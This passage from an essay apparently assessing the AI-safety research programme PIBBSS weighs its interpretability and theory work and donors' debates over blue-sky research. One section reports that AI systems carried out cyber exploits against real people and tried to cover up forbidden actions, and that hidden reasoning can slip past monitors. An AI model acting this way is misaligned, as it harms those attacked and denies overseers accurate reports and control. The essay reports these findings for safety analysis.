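Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to interpretability in the 2024 fellowship. He studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers often try to interpret these features one at a time, which works best if the features are roughly independent.

Clarke found that features do not activate independently. If two unrelated features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, they should coincide on about one token in 10,000. PIBBSS reports a heavy-tailed pattern instead, with a few combinations occurring far more often than chance would predict. Some features may therefore make sense only as part of a group. Levinson's search of Gemma also used groups of features, but it grouped them by direction rather than by how often they coincide.

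Clarke's case is weak evidence of transfer, because it is hard to say what biology contributed. PIBBSS credits his scientific background with bringing methodological rigour, which is valuable but is not a concept or result from biomedicine. An interpretability researcher with no knowledge of cells could have run the same analysis. PIBBSS also says that the finding challenges basic assumptions about sparse autoencoders, but it gives no example of a developer changing how it checks its models. It believes Clarke was very unlikely to have changed careers without its help, and if that is right, it deserves a good deal of credit for recruiting him.

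### When is an analogy evidence?

Two systems can resemble each other for unrelated reasons, in which case we can't use knowledge of one to draw conclusions about the other. The dispute over Hubinger and colleagues' comparison of AI training to human evolution shows how serious this problem is.

The important difference between evolution and training is how directly they shape behaviour. Evolution changes genomes, and a genome only sets up a brain, which then learns from a lifetime of experience. Training directly adjusts the numbers that produce a model's behaviour, and developers can look at that behaviour and train again. One could just as well compare training to a child's upbringing, which suggests a more hopeful conclusion because many people keep the values they grew up with. The conclusion depends largely on which comparison one chooses, and further facts about evolution won't show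 which choice is right. Only knowledge of how training works can do that, and a researcher who has that knowledge may not need the analogy.

Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. This means the same danger is possible in AI, but we can't infer from it how likely the danger is. PIBBSS conceded much of the objection in 2022, when it judged that the correspondence between evolution and deep learning was still too thin to use.

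The best reply is to judge a borrowed idea by the new predictions it makes. If an idea from physics or biology correctly predicts something about neural networks that researchers had no other reason to expect, it no longer matters how much the two systems resemble each other. Computational mechanics passes this test because it predicted the shape of the network's beliefs before anyone looked for it, and the network could easily have failed to match. The argument applies to anything that predicts well, so it depends on the task a transformer shares with other predictors, not on its resemblance to a physical system.

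The experiment could have failed, because a good predictor must hold this information in some form, but not necessarily one that linear regression can read. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The discovery that ordinary training leads to the linear form was therefore informative.

Few borrowed ideas have met this standard. To meet it, the evolutionary comparison would have to specify which kinds of training produce which unintended goals, and researchers would then have to find those goals in actual models. Weil's scheme implies that developers facing such penalties would take fewer risks, but nobody can test this until some jurisdiction tries the scheme. Ammann sets a higher standard still, wanting theories good enough to let people design systems that reliably behave as intended. So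 far, researchers have used belief geometry only to change which letter a model expects next.

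## Is the research too far from frontier AI, or moving too close to it?

The belief-geometry research, PIBBSS's clearest success, took two years to get from a four-layer transformer to open language models, and it still has no known use in making a model safer. One criticism of PIBBSS's approach is therefore that its results reach real systems too slowly to help. When Ryan Kidd of MATS donated to PIBBSS in September 2024, he raised nearly the opposite concern, warning it against drifting into mainstream research on current models.

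### How indirect is the work?

After its first summer, PIBBSS wrote that the impact of its conceptual projects was "mostly indirect". It expected them to improve predictions of how AI systems will behave, and to give later researchers ideas for specifying what a system should do or interpreting what it is doing. About half of the projects were conceptual, and only two of the 20 fellows did experimental or applied work on machine learning.

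For the details, PIBBSS referred readers to Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. They examined a research programme in agent foundations pursued mainly by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found that its supporters and critics had four different arguments in mind:

- The research is useful for some safety problems, for instance by showing how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail. It need not be the most important kind of safety research.
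- Nobody can align advanced AI without being less confused about what agents are, even if a precise theory never arrives. Proponents compare the present situation to planning a Moon landing before the invention of calculus.
- A precise theory would let people build at least one advanced AI system whose reasoning they understand.
- A precise theory would let people predict roughly how any AI system will act, including one trained by methods that nobody fully understands.

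Predicting any system is much harder than building one that people understand. But if companies keep training neural networks, being able to predict any system would help more, because a theory for building another kind of system is useful only if somebody builds it.

PIBBSS's 2022 account fits the two more modest arguments. By 2024 its goal was much closer to prediction. It told donors in a funding application that it wanted a science good enough to support precise and confident statements about a system's behaviour, during training and in use. In the same application, PIBBSS put significant credence on superintelligent AI arriving within about three to 15 years. It had therefore set itself a harder goal while believing it might have little time to reach it.

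Rice and Manheim also describe levels of indirection, meaning the assumptions that must all hold for a theory to lead to a safer system. PIBBSS's early project on rainforests and AI services, for example, needed at least three: that the ecological pattern holds in other habitats, that it carries over to AI, and that somebody could act on the answer. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true (an invented figure), all three would hold about 34 per cent of the time. A project can therefore be reasonable at every step and still be unlikely to succeed.

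Others in AI safety have similar doubts about theory in general. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and relying too much on theoretical argument was one of the most common mistakes they saw in the field. But the experts also often said that a fundamental science of AI could help prevent a disaster. The interviews also didn't include anyone from MIRI, because nobody there was available. MIRI later moved away from agent foundations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI's explanation that it had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

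These doubts apply to only part of PIBBSS, since about five of the 20 fellows in 2022 worked on agent foundations. Zvi Mowshowitz assessed PIBBSS by name and wished it had bigger successes, but he was criticizing its results, not necessarily how far its research is from current models.

### Pressure for results within 18 months

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards shorter-term work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research likely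 to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons come from problems with existing models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did.

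This makes PIBBSS's long-term research more neglected, which is a reason to fund it. But the people best placed to use a new theory of neural networks now have less time for one that might take five years to become useful. Lindsey's team is, however, continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. They would be interested in a theory that predicted how a model will behave outside its training data, but computational mechanics doesn't yet offer one.

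### Kidd's case for blue-sky research

Kidd's $25,000 was the minimum PIBBSS's project needed on Manifund. He said the money would make little difference given PIBBSS's large budget, but he hoped it would give other donors time to consider the project.

In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd preferred the overall research portfolio of MATS, where about half of the technical research was basic and half applied, to that of PIBBSS. He supported PIBBSS for what it could add to the research that others were already supporting. He argued that AI companies and MATS covered much of the field, while large safety funders were moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. This left blue-sky research, meaning basic research with uncertain but possibly large returns, neglected. Kidd left the evaluation of such research to experts, so his support rests more on its neglect and on trust in PIBBSS than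 on a judgement of particular projects.

He hoped PIBBSS would develop people he called Connectors, who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new research fields. They can take years to develop and few employers look for them, but those who succeed often start organisations. Adam Shai of Simplex fits the description well.

Kidd thought Connectors ideally need 12 to 24 months of training, and that MATS suits them badly partly because it lasts ten weeks. The PIBBSS fellowship is hardly longer, and MATS offers an optional four-month extension. On length alone, PIBBSS's much smaller affiliate programme suits Connectors better.

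His main reservation was that PIBBSS seemed to be moving from high-variance research towards mainstream interpretability. The shift might attract more funding, he wrote, but AI safety needed a home for "weird ideas" and PIBBSS was the most reputable candidate. If PIBBSS funded the same projects as everyone else, his reason for donating would largely disappear.

### Would anyone use the results in time?

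Kidd saw PIBBSS partly as insurance, because he thought its research might be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than he expects. For instance, early AI systems might fail to help solve alignment, or a model might suddenly become too capable for the methods that had kept it safe, which alignment researchers call a sharp left turn. The research could also matter more if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, because there would be more time to finish it.

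The commenter James Lucassen doubted that this insurance would work. He argued that alignment would be much easier with a slow takeoff, in which AI goes gradually from roughly human ability to far beyond it, so all the prominent approaches rely on one. He expected developers to use those easier methods even if agent foundations produced good results. People would probably be fine without the theory if takeoff was slow, but if it was fast, developers would not have adopted the theory and everyone would die.

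Lucassen saw two ways he could be wrong. Researchers might find evidence of a fast takeoff strong enough to make companies pause or change their plans. Or the theory might lead to a method so good that companies would prefer it even in a slow takeoff. He thought both unlikely, but added that more work on them might still be worth the effort.

Kidd replied that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than how soon advanced AI arrives and whether sharp left turns happen. He saw agent foundations as most useful in two situations. In the first, AI progress stalls, leaving time to design highly reliable agents. In the second, people build AI systems capable of alignment research, halt work on superintelligence and use those systems to research how to align it. Existing theory would then help human overseers judge what the systems produced.

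Lucassen partly accepted this. He still saw a problem with the first scenario, but he said that helping human overseers was probably the most persuasive argument for agent foundations he knew of. A stall also looks less likely now than it did in 2024, given the gains in ability that Lindsey reports. The overseer argument has its own weakness, because it requires companies or governments to stop work on superintelligence at the right moment. It also requires theory that overseers can read and check, so work that exists only in a mentor's head, like some of the 2022 projects, would be of little use to them.

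The objection applies most strongly to research that depends on developers building AI in a new way, and less to research on the networks they already train. For example, researchers can study a transformer's belief geometry without changing how it works, although someone would still have to turn the findings into a useful safety tool.

### Nora Ammann's reply

Ammann agreed with much of Kidd's post, including the value of Connectors. She also said she had been dissatisfied with PIBBSS's early outputs because many theoretical ideas had looked compelling but never led to anything useful. She thought this happened because nothing in the research process forced people to turn abstract ideas into testable claims. Without that feedback, she argued, theorists struggle to know what to work on next or whether they are making progress.

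She wanted PIBBSS to support ambitious projects that begin with theory and find ways to test it. In her view, a project with no link to experiments yet could still be worth supporting, but finding that link should be a main source of progress.

She also wanted PIBBSS to develop early-stage ideas until other people could judge them. She proposed moving research ideas from levels 1–3 to levels 5–7 on the technology readiness scale, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use. An idea at levels 5–7 should have enough evidence to find support elsewhere. Few other organisations do this work, so it is a sensible role for PIBBSS. But her example is Shai's work, which was already fairly mature, so it is weak evidence of whether PIBBSS can help with the earliest stages.

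Ammann favoured having about 10 to 15 per cent of the fellowship cohort do empirical machine learning. Above 20 per cent, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential.

### Lucas Teixeira's reply

Teixeira denied that PIBBSS was abandoning blue-sky work, saying its central aim was still to find new concepts without pressure for short-term applications. He thought today's deep-learning systems were better approximations of future advanced AI than most other things one could study, but that researchers make predictable mistakes when they forget these systems are only approximations.

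Experts disagree about whether the first human-level AI will resemble a language model. In the interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven expected it to be roughly a language model with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of those interviewed, pointed out that many people had recently expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. But two of the seven thought language models deserved attention however likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can study them now.

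Teixeira preferred quick experiments on current models to the traditional order of philosophy first, then mathematics, then engineering. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, questioned this. He agreed that most of the work that founded new scientific fields had involved evidence, but said it was often in forms that other scientists of the day would have found strange. He could not imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot (a founder of thermodynamics) or Claude Shannon (the founder of information theory) saying that they depended on immediate feedback from existing systems. This raises the question of whether PIBBSS would have admitted them.

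Teixeira thought it would. He mainly opposed the idea that researchers need long periods of philosophy before doing empirical work, and he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industry of their time. This is a fair answer for Carnot, whose general theory came from thinking about steam engines, but it doesn't address Darwin, who spent decades on his theory and would have fit poorly in a programme that wanted quick experiments. Scholl's examples support contact with evidence, but not a rule about how soon it should come.

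Teixeira also said that his own preferences should not decide everything PIBBSS supports. He saw a case for hosting more work he would not choose himself, because MIRI had changed direction. His preferences had the most influence on the affiliate programme, which he and a small team ran. The fellowship was meant to take more varied risks, and mentors made the final choice of fellows. So if the range of PIBBSS's research was narrowing, one would expect to see it first among the affiliates.

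### A mentor's case for some mainstream work

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher and recent PIBBSS mentor, argued in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that Kidd was conflating doing some interpretability with doing only interpretability. He wanted empirical researchers to make up 10 to 20 per cent of fellows, with about half of those in interpretability, which would mean one or two interpretability researchers in a cohort of 20.

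Bloom thought that even this work would not duplicate MATS. PIBBSS takes people whom MATS might reject, and a programme that selects strictly for the usual signs of competence may end up with people who think alike. Interpretability is also young enough to need unusual ideas. He had seen theorists and experimenters learn from each other at a PIBBSS retreat, and suspected that debates in AI safety sometimes suffer when either group is missing.

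Bloom worked in the field he was defending, so he had an interest in the answer. But his proposal was modest, leaving at least 80 per cent of places for the kinds of research Kidd wanted to protect. By PIBBSS's count, two of its 20 fellows in 2022 were doing experimental or applied machine learning, so Ammann's and Bloom's ranges both start at the fellowship's original share of 10 per cent.

### PIBBSS's strategy between theory and machine learning

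PIBBSS told donors that it stood between pure theory and mainstream machine learning. It criticised both, but its complaints about the mainstream were more specific. It thought that testing a model's behaviour was not enough without also examining its internals. It faulted interpretability researchers for relying on plausible labels for parts of a network without doing enough to show that the labels were accurate. It also expected industry to put plenty of effort into training methods such as human feedback anyway.

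Lindsey's account of models that reason without writing their reasoning down supports the point about outward behaviour. The criticism of interpretability is also sound, but it applies equally to research PIBBSS helped start, as Levinson's mixed results with random groups of features show.

PIBBSS's alternative is to understand AI systems well enough to be justifiably confident that they will work the first time it really matters. It compared this to civil engineering, which progressed from building bridges that often collapsed to estimating precisely how much weight a bridge can bear. PIBBSS argued that such a science would help whether AI advanced gradually or through a sharp left turn. A finished science would help in both cases, but a half-finished one may be much less useful if the sharp left turn comes early.

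*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, which Teixeira posted in autumn 2024, proposes a way to choose research questions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In the United States, for example, nuclear reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below one in 10,000 per year. They can calculate this because they understand the physics. Nobody understands AI well enough to make a comparable calculation for a powerful model, so the paper proposes that basic researchers work on what a future safety case would need.

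The proposal takes as its model Louis Pasteur, whose research on microorganisms served both biology and public health. It also cites Shannon, whose theory grew partly out of wartime work on secure communication. The proposal explains why different kinds of research need different help. Applied scientists can usually see why interpretability matters for safety. Agent foundations deals with safety directly, but in language they find hard to follow, so it needs people to translate it. Computational mechanics first needed someone to notice its relevance, and PIBBSS wants to do that job. Outsiders who get a poor introduction to AI safety may do harm by making AI more capable without making it safer.

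This answers the charge that the research is too indirect better than a general appeal to basic science does. But the proposal leaves the details of the safety cases for later and allows projects to drift into blue-sky research. Until PIBBSS says which gaps matter most, researchers could justify almost any project as serving some future safety case. The proposal would be more useful if PIBBSS named a gap, such as not knowing how far good behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and recruited people whose field has dealt with something similar.

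### Have the later projects moved too close?

Among the 12 fellows of 2024, Matthew Clarke studied the internal features of neural networks and another fellow studied cooperation among language models. These two make up 17 per cent of the cohort, slightly above Ammann's preferred range. A third fellow, the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich, used geometric analysis to study why deep learning generalises. Including him would raise the share to 25 per cent, but using mathematics to explain neural networks is close to what Kidd wanted PIBBSS to support. Counting every project that involves machine learning therefore exaggerates any shift towards mainstream research.

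The main evidence for 2025 and 2026 is PIBBSS's calls for applications, which don't suggest that it narrowed its focus to interpretability. The track added in 2025 was on cooperative AI, a subject to which economists and political theorists can contribute a lot, and the 2026 calls were as broad as earlier ones. The calls don't show whether the projects PIBBSS chose were equally varied.

The joint programmes with the Fields Institute and Iliad support Kidd's fear more than the fellowship does. They offer little to a legal theorist or an ecologist, so PrincInt could become narrower if they grow faster than the fellowship. It could do so without becoming mainstream, because a postdoc who applies renormalisation to neural networks would still be doing speculative basic research, which few AI companies are likely to fund while they want results within 18 months.
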